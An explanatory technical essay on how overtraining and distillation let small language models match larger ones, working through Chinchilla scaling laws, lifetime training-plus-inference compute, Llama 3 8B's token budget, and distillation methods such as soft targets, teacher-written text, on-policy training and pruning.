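# Distillation and Overtraining in Small Language Models, and Whether Their Gains Count as Algorithmic Progress

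## What does capability per unit of training compute mean?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. For several years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger. Some small models have since matched much larger ones from a year or two earlier, including members of Google's Gemma family and the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Two practices explain much of this. Overtraining means giving a small model far more text than would be efficient if only the computation used in training mattered. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Whether the resulting gains count as progress in AI methods depends on how one weighs what a model can do against the computation used to make it.

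### Parameters, tokens and operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, N, is the number of parameters it has. Nearly all of them are weights. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

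*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) relates these quantities with two rules of thumb. Running a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass through the network to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs (*CWM*, 2025). Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run of D tokens.

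Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes to the 5.76 × 10²³ that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, and the compute for this step grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *CWM*, attention adds about 2 percent to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 when the model handles 2,000 tokens at a time. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes nearly as much compute as everything else combined.

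Under these two rules, dividing the 6ND operations for training by the 2N operations per token for inference gives 3D tokens. Inference therefore takes more total compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

### The loss formula and the best split

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, or cross-entropy. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent.

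Loss turns out to be predictable. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted positive constants.

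Now fix the budget, C. Since C is about 6ND, every increase in N has to come out of D. Make the model 1 percent bigger and it can read only about 1 percent fewer tokens, so the size penalty falls by about α percent while the data penalty rises by about β percent. Growing the model is worthwhile as long as the first change outweighs the second. The best split lies where they cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

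Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). In practice α and β are nearly equal, so both exponents are close to one half. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Those constants give the following results for four ways of allocating Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

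| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,500 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.025 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 19 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 2.050 |

These figures extrapolate far beyond the models used for the fit, so their last digits are not very reliable. The important pattern is that loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter and rises on either side, gently at first. Even small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up. With the best split between parameters and tokens at every budget, cutting the part of the loss above E by a tenth still takes about 1.8 times the compute.

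A model at the bottom of this valley is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training one, Chinchilla, on roughly Gopher's compute budget, with 1.4 trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's count. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly against Gopher's 60.0, and did better in 51 subjects. It also needed only a quarter as much compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and the mix of training text, and had only these two runs at large scale.

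This overturned earlier advice. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they advised training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the weights are adjusted as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. Developers had meanwhile followed the earlier advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter.

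Researchers have since checked the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team estimated the best split in three ways. The published constants from the third, the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, well above both the other two estimates and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper and showed that the constants fitted them badly. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and the corrected constants give about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous, by up to 15.2 percent for some models. When they reran the fit with each reading of the counts, the ratio stayed near 20.

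So the result holds up well, but the best ratio is not always 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality text lowers it. The formula can also be improved. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got a clearly better fit on their own models by raising the sum of the two penalties to a further power.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to put different tests on one scale, uses training compute as the resource in its definition. Better data counts as well as better code, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

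Suppose an old method needs 10²² FLOP to score 60 on some test, and a new one needs 5 × 10²¹. The new method is twice as efficient. A developer can use it to reach the same score with half the compute, or use the full 10²² FLOP to train a model that would have required 2 × 10²² FLOP with the old method. This last figure is the run's effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

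The move from Gopher to Chinchilla is a real example of about this size. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher. A compute-optimal model with 47 billion parameters, trained on 890 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the 6ND rule gives for Gopher. The saving comes from dividing the compute budget differently between parameters and training tokens, and didn't require a new kind of network.

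But a single multiplier like "twofold" is often too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains depend strongly on the scale of training and on the older method used for comparison. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. Under Kaplan's advice, models drift further from the best split as budgets grow, so correcting the split helps large developers more than small ones.

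A deeper problem is that researchers rarely observe better methods directly when they estimate these multipliers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the conventional model, in which capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, so growth in quality is whatever growth in capability compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as the growth in output left over after counting labor and capital. This method therefore counts any improvement that comes from something other than training compute as algorithmic progress, even if better algorithms did not cause it.

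### Catching up and moving ahead

Algorithmic progress can mean two things. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The term appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post whose title gives the higher of its two main estimates. Frontier progress is the rise in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods rather than from more compute.

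Catch-up is the easier of the two to measure. It requires only a target score and the release dates and training compute of the models that reached it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 a newer network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute.

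When a capability first appears at the frontier, no earlier model has it, so there is no earlier compute figure to compare. Hernandez and Brown proposed asking how much compute it would have taken to reach the new level by scaling up the old methods, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Researchers can estimate this by extending the old methods' scaling curves, though the estimates may be enormous. Hernandez and Brown guessed that a 2013 game-playing system might have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more, to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players. They concluded that reductions in the compute needed for old capabilities probably capture the smaller part of progress.

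The same invention can improve both quantities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given performance because it becomes cheaper, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. An improved network design does both. A technique that needs an existing, stronger model to learn from can make last year's capability cheap without helping developers who have no stronger model to copy.

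### Costs outside the training run

All these measures count only the compute used in training. Hernandez and Brown chose this deliberately because they were more interested in which systems people could build than in what it costs to run them. A company with millions of users has more reason to care about running costs. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table takes nearly five times as much compute to train as a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss, which would have about 32 billion parameters and train on some 620 billion tokens. But in use the smaller model needs about 16 billion operations per token, a quarter of what the larger one needs. Its developer may have made an excellent decision, even though a chart of capability against training compute would show the model as a step backward.

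Distillation distorts the same chart in the other direction. Training a student of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens uses 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, the figure a reader would expect to find in a database. If its teacher is a model like Chinchilla, training the teacher took another 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher over the student's text, to produce the probabilities the student learns from, adds 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher therefore accounts for about 15 times as much compute as the student's own training run. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress because compute from outside the final training run may have shaped the result.

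A small model can be both distilled and overtrained. Its recorded training compute may then be too low, because it omits the teacher's compute, and also higher than the model's capability required, because the developer used extra training compute to make the model cheaper to run.

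## What does training a small model far past the compute-optimal point buy?

Overtraining uses extra training compute to produce a model that is cheaper to run. It does not make each training operation more effective.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens of text, though it estimated that the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size was about 200 billion (Meta, 2024). Meta wrote that larger models could match the smaller ones with less training compute, but that people generally prefer the smaller ones because they are much more efficient to run.

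### The price of Llama 3 8B

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The loss formula, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, predicts a loss of 2.022, which includes a size penalty of 0.173 and a data penalty of 0.032.

A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as the 8-billion-parameter model would have 33.8 billion parameters and train on 645 billion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train, but running it takes 16 billion operations per token, a little under a quarter of the larger model's 68 billion.

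The small model takes an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train but saves about 52 billion FLOP on each token in use. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 11.4 trillion tokens, which would take a little over three years at 10 billion tokens a day.

The training overhead is less certain than the break-even point. With Hoffmann's original constants, training takes only 2.5 times the optimal compute, compared with 5.5 times under the refit. The break-even point hardly changes, at 10 trillion tokens with the original constants.

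This table applies the same calculation to other model sizes, all with a predicted loss of 2.022. The fourth column gives how many tokens a model must process in use before its total compute, including training, falls below that of the 33.8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the number of tokens at which that size uses the least total compute of any size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Breaks even after | Best choice at |
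|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8 billion | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | – | no use |
| 17 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 12 billion | 3.4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.6 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 11.4 trillion | 190 trillion |
| 6 billion | 160 trillion | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 100 trillion | 6,000 trillion |

Halving the model's size takes about 25 percent more training compute, but going from 8 billion parameters to 6 billion multiplies training compute by eight, because extra text reduces only the data penalty and not the size penalty. Below about 4.9 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the total allowed for both penalties, so by this formula no amount of text would be enough.

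### Counting the whole life of the model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this trade into a general method. Where Hoffmann's team fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss, they fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's life:

total = 6ND + 2NT

Here T is the number of tokens the model processes in use, counting both input and output. The developer has to guess T before training starts. When T is small relative to D, the Chinchilla split is close to the best. As T grows, the best choice becomes a smaller model trained on more text.

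The last column of the table comes from the same calculation. Suppose Meta had made its model 1 percent smaller and kept the loss the same. By the refitted formula, it would have needed 5.2 percent more training text, so training compute would have risen by about 4.2 percent, or 3 × 10²² FLOP. Each token processed in use would have required 160 million fewer operations. The savings would equal the extra training compute after 190 trillion tokens, so 8 billion parameters minimizes total compute only at that level of use.

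An overtrained model can break even with the compute-optimal model and still be far from the best choice. At 11.4 trillion inference tokens, Llama 3 8B and the compute-optimal model have used the same total compute for training and inference. A model of about 13 billion parameters, trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, would have used 43 percent less than either.

Sardana and colleagues give similar examples. A developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, can save 17 percent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens in use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent. They used Hoffmann's original constants, and the refitted ones would give larger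 savings.

By this count, Meta seems to have trained for too long, but operations are a poor stand-in for money. Hardware typically runs at 40 to 60 percent of its peak speed during training. When a model writes its answers, utilization can fall to around 1 percent, because producing one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues also did the calculation in dollars, assuming 50 percent utilization for training and reading prompts and 1 percent for writing answers. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 percent more operations than the model that minimizes operations, but it costs 36 percent more than the model that minimizes cost.

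The same ratio changes the conclusion about Llama 3 8B. If an operation spent on writing takes fifty times as much hardware time as one spent on training, the 190 trillion tokens shrink to 3.8 trillion written tokens, and the break-even point falls to about 230 billion. One percent is at the low end, and a provider that serves many users at once will do better, so the true figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table. A small model also responds faster and fits in less memory, benefits that neither calculation includes. Since Meta gave the weights away, it bore the training cost while everyone who ran the model got the saving, part of which can reach users as lower prices.

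### Whether the formula holds this far out

Nearly all the runs behind the Chinchilla formula used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so applying it at 1,900 is a long extrapolation. In early 2024, it was unclear whether small models would stop improving.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted a curve to a handful of small runs that took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in all. They used it to accurately predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which was 32 times the optimal ratio and took 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined.

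They also rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute, C, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

The constants a, b and η come from the fit, and the form assumes that size and data have equal exponents. The ratio M appears only inside the bracket, so the exponent on C does not depend on it. On logarithmic axes, the loss above E therefore falls along parallel lines as C grows, one for each ratio, and the lines for heavily overtrained models are higher.

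A given degree of overtraining therefore requires the same multiple of the optimal compute at every scale. With exponents close to the refitted ones, training at 32 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 2.7 times the compute of an optimal model with the same loss.

Sardana and colleagues went further past the compute-optimal point, training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Their smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the larger models only to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and those showed no plateau either. They read this as evidence against a critical size below which a model can never match a larger compute-optimal one. That inference is weaker than it looks, because in the formula, too, loss keeps falling forever but never gets below the floor set by the size penalty.

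They also found that the formula, when fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios, overstated how much further text would help at extreme ones. Models kept learning, but more slowly than predicted, so the real overhead of Llama 3 8B may be higher than 5.5.

### Chinchilla's compute, Chinchilla's score

Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the model scored 67.6 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, released two years later, took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 66.6 percent, according to the model card reproduced in Nous Research's *Meta Llama 3 8B*. These figures alone show no improvement in MMLU score for the training compute used.

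The refitted formula predicts a higher loss for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, than for Chinchilla (2.022 versus 1.974). Even with unlimited text, the smaller model's predicted loss would fall only to 1.990. Gopher, with a predicted loss of 2.00, scored 60.0 on MMLU. With the methods and text of 2022, Meta's model should have scored below Gopher, but it almost matched Chinchilla.

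Something else must have made up the difference. With the 2022 recipe, Llama 3 8B should have performed like a compute-optimal model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It performed about as well as one trained with 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, an improvement of roughly 4.5 times in effective compute. Making the model small offset all of that gain and slightly more. If the formula overestimates performance at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, as Sardana's team found, the improvement was even larger.

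The estimate relies on a single benchmark, MMLU, and a developer can raise an MMLU score by choosing training text that resembles exam material, without making the model much better at predicting text in general. The predicted losses also apply to Chinchilla's data and tokenizer, so nobody can check the figure of 2.022 against a loss that Meta measured. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. A comparison with Meta's previous generation gives a similar result. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 69.7 on MMLU after about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and Llama 3 8B came within about three points of it with slightly less training compute and about one-ninth of the parameters.

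*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the improvement to better and more varied data and to more training, and says that the architecture barely changed. Meta removed duplicate pages, filtered the rest with classifiers trained on quality labels from Llama 2, and tested different mixtures of text on small models. The mixture it chose was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. A new tokenizer also raised the average amount of English text per token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same compute covered about a quarter more text.

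Distillation probably doesn't explain the base model's score. Meta used its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller ones, but only in the later tuning stage, and that model was still in training when Llama 3 8B came out.

### Many attempts at each problem

The lifetime sum assumes that a model answers each question once. Many systems now spend much more compute per question, by writing out long reasoning or trying several times. Long reasoning raises T, and repeated attempts raise both T and the chance of success.

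Suppose a model solves a given problem one time in ten. If it makes 27 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94 percent. A model 27 times larger could make only one attempt with the same compute, so it would need to be right 94 percent of the time to match that.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose models by considering the compute needed to use them as well as to train them. They set one budget for training, 6ND, and another for use, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. They then looked for the combination of N, D and k that gave the best result, using data from 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight simple tasks.

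At every training budget tested, the best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule would suggest. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference, the best model for predicting the last word of a passage had 37 million parameters. It was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and the inference budget allowed it 27 attempts at each passage. It succeeded on 49.9 percent of the passages, while the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and was allowed two attempts, succeeded on 27.3 percent. The gap was wider on a synthetic arithmetic task, at 57.9 percent against 18.4 percent.

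When models get several attempts at each problem, overtraining gives better answers for the same training budget. This is a gain per training FLOP only if there is also compute to run the attempts and a way to tell which one is right. Roberts and colleagues count a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, which is a fair measure for code with tests or proofs with a checker, but not for an essay or a medical question. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks both kinds did very badly, with scores of 0.14 percent and 0.07 percent on one set of school science questions. The small models kept their advantage after further training on the tasks themselves, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat.

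### How far developers have gone

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown by a factor of 3.1 per year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The trend is clearest among models of about the same size. In Epoch AI's data, training tokens per parameter rose from 20 for Chinchilla in March 2022 to 29 for Llama 2 70B in July 2023, 214 for Llama 3 70B in April 2024, and 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024.

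Part of the growth in the headline figure reflects a change in model design, because the figure counts only active parameters. Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. For Kimi K2, from July 2025, the figures are 484 and 15.5. How overtrained such a model is depends on which count one uses, and the Chinchilla formula does not determine which to use because it describes ordinary dense networks.

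For dense models, growth in the ratio affects the trend in training efficiency more than its level does. If every developer overtrained by the same factor each year, training compute would be higher by a fixed multiple and the trend would look the same. If the typical ratio instead rose by a factor of 3.1 in one year, to 20 times the optimum, the training compute needed for a given loss would rise by a factor of about 1.6, according to the formula from Gadre's team with the same exponents as before. Methods would have to improve by the same factor that year to keep measured training efficiency flat.

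### Where it stops paying

Training a small model far past the compute-optimal point keeps lowering its loss, but with diminishing returns. An 8-billion-parameter model's predicted loss falls by 0.12 between 200 billion and 15 trillion training tokens. Doubling the data to 30 trillion tokens would lower it by only 0.007 more and take another 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta, however, reported that performance kept improving log-linearly up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning by about the same amount with each doubling. Both can be true, because Sardana and colleagues found that a given drop in loss raises test scores more when the loss is already low.

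Heavy overtraining can also make a model harder to adapt. Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining, using the same method for each. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of versions with half as much pretraining.

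All these versions came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained new models of 15 to 90 million parameters, letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run, and found the same pattern. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and found that it did more damage the longer a model had trained. Pretraining makes a model better but also more fragile, and past some point the fragility outweighs the improvement. Gentler fine-tuning postpones that point, but the model then learns less from the fine-tuning.

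Most developers are still far from this limit. The trouble in OLMo-1B began beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. The team saw none in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B's ratio is between the two, and its instruction-tuned version scored 68.4 on MMLU, slightly above the base model. That is reassuring, but we don't know how a version with less pretraining would have done.

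Overtraining also makes a model harder to compress. To save memory, people often round a model's weights to fewer bits after training, a step called quantization. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it takes up 4. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, at every model size, rounding raised the loss more when the model had trained on more text. The increase was smaller in larger models and grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. The paper suggests that a model packs more information into each weight as it trains on more text, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past a certain amount of text, more training makes the compressed model worse even though the original keeps improving. This is a particular problem for overtraining because people who want a small model to save memory will often want to compress it too.

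The last constraint on overtraining is the supply of text. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter. This was close to compute-optimal, since Meta's scaling experiments had suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best split. Matching Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters would have taken about 760 trillion tokens, some fifty times the text Meta had collected, and about fifty times the compute. A developer with 15 trillion good tokens can therefore overtrain an 8-billion-parameter model heavily but a 405-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Where a larger model already exists, training the small one on its outputs may be a cheaper way to get some of the same gain.

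## How does a small model learn from a larger one?

Ordinary pretraining shows a model which word came next in a text. Distillation also shows it a larger model's estimates of which other words could have come next.

Suppose the training text continues "I work at the" with "gym". In ordinary pretraining, the target is 1 for "gym" and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probabilities for the next word after the same phrase. Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. The table uses invented numbers and a four-word vocabulary.

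| Next word | Student's probability | Target from the text | Push on the score | Target from the teacher | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| restaurant | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| gym | 0.20 | 1 | +0.80 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| because | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

Ordinary training lowers the student's score for "hospital" twice as much as its score for "because", although "hospital" is a sensible continuation and "because" is not. With enough text this evens out, since other writers who use the phrase will mention hospitals. But most longer passages occur only once, so the student rarely sees a second continuation of the same context, whereas the teacher supplies the alternatives immediately.

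### The distillation loss

The student's ordinary loss on this word is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The distillation loss averages the negative logarithm of the student's probability over every word in the vocabulary, weighting each by the teacher's probability, which gives 1.26 here. The lowest possible value is 1.07, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the version that most later work uses. It has two settings, a mixing weight λ and a temperature τ:

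L = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × L_teacher

L_teacher = −τ² × Σ p(a) ln q(a)

L_text is the ordinary loss. In the second line, p(a) and q(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores, called logits, before they are converted to probabilities, so a higher temperature gives flatter probabilities. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Flattening helps when the teacher is nearly certain, because differences among tiny probabilities otherwise barely affect the loss. It also shrinks the training signal by a factor of about τ², which the τ² in the formula offsets. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

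The best settings depend on the task. Hinton's team used a temperature of 20 for recognizing handwritten digits, and generally got the best results with a low weight on the true labels. Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 worked best for language models, and suspect that earlier researchers favored higher temperatures because they repeated their training data. Busbridge's team also found that learning only from the teacher (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mix of teacher and true labels.

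Lu and Liu (2026) found in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that a mixture was generally better. The best weight on the teacher rose from 0.2 for the weakest teachers to around 0.8 for strong ones. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because some of their teachers had trained on only 10 billion tokens, and a student should not rely heavily on such teachers.

### Four ways to use a teacher

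The compute figures below use the earlier example of a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 70 billion. Training the student takes 48 billion FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes 140 billion.

Developers can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities during pretraining. They feed the same text to both models, calculate the teacher's probabilities at every position, and update only the student's weights. Developers need access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. The teacher is usually the developer's own model or one with downloadable weights. The two models together take 188 billion FLOP per token, about three-quarters of it for the teacher.

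A developer can avoid spending extra compute on running the teacher by saving its outputs while it trains. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, describe this as current practice, with developers discarding the outputs from early in training. Storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 256 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Developers therefore often keep only a sample of the probabilities at each position. Goyal's team found that sampling 128 probabilities per position worked about as well as keeping the full set, and that sampling even one worked better than ordinary pretraining.

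Another approach is to train the student on text that the teacher has written. The developer gives the teacher a set of prompts and collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out. The developer then removes bad answers, such as those with a wrong final result, and trains the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The student never receives the teacher's probabilities directly, but each token is a random draw from them, so over many draws the average target matches them, with some sampling noise.

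This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if the teacher is available only through a paid service, and the student can use any tokenizer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to make smaller reasoning models from its R1 model. The teacher's compute goes into generating text, which is the least efficient use of the hardware, and the amount of compute depends on how much text the student needs. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic text, Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget.

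Both methods train the student on text that it did not write. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. If the student makes an error in the third line of a proof, it learns what the teacher would have written there and how the teacher would continue after the error.

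On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which a service that returns only answers does not provide. Each token takes 16 billion FLOP for the student to write, 140 billion for the teacher to process, and 48 billion for the update. The teacher can process a finished answer in parallel, which is much faster than writing one. But the developer cannot save the teacher's outputs in advance, because the student's answers change as it learns. Goyal and colleagues report that on-policy distillation has outperformed training on teacher-written answers.

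Finally, a developer can build the student out of the teacher by pruning, which removes parts of a large model, such as whole layers or some of the units within them. The smaller model usually performs badly at first, so the developer retrains it with the original as its teacher. This method requires the teacher's weights as well as its outputs. Retraining takes as much compute per token as training a student from scratch to match the teacher's probabilities, but a pruned model starts with much of what the teacher learned and should need fewer tokens.

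An early example is DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues made from Google's BERT, a model that fills in missing words (*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, 2019). They kept every second layer of BERT, which reduced it from 110 million parameters to 66 million, and trained the smaller model to match BERT's probabilities. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's average score on nine language tasks and ran about 60 percent faster. Training it took eight graphics processors about 90 hours, on top of the compute already used to train BERT.

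Sanh's team then removed one ingredient at a time. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's layers lowered the average score by 3.69 points, more than removing any part of the loss. Removing the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 2.96 points, and removing the ordinary loss on the true words lowered it by only 0.31. Much of DistilBERT's quality therefore came from inheriting BERT's weights, which a student can't do if its design differs from its teacher's.

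### Why it works

Researchers do not agree on why distillation helps. Hinton and colleagues emphasized the information in the relative probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers, which show how it generalizes. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot.

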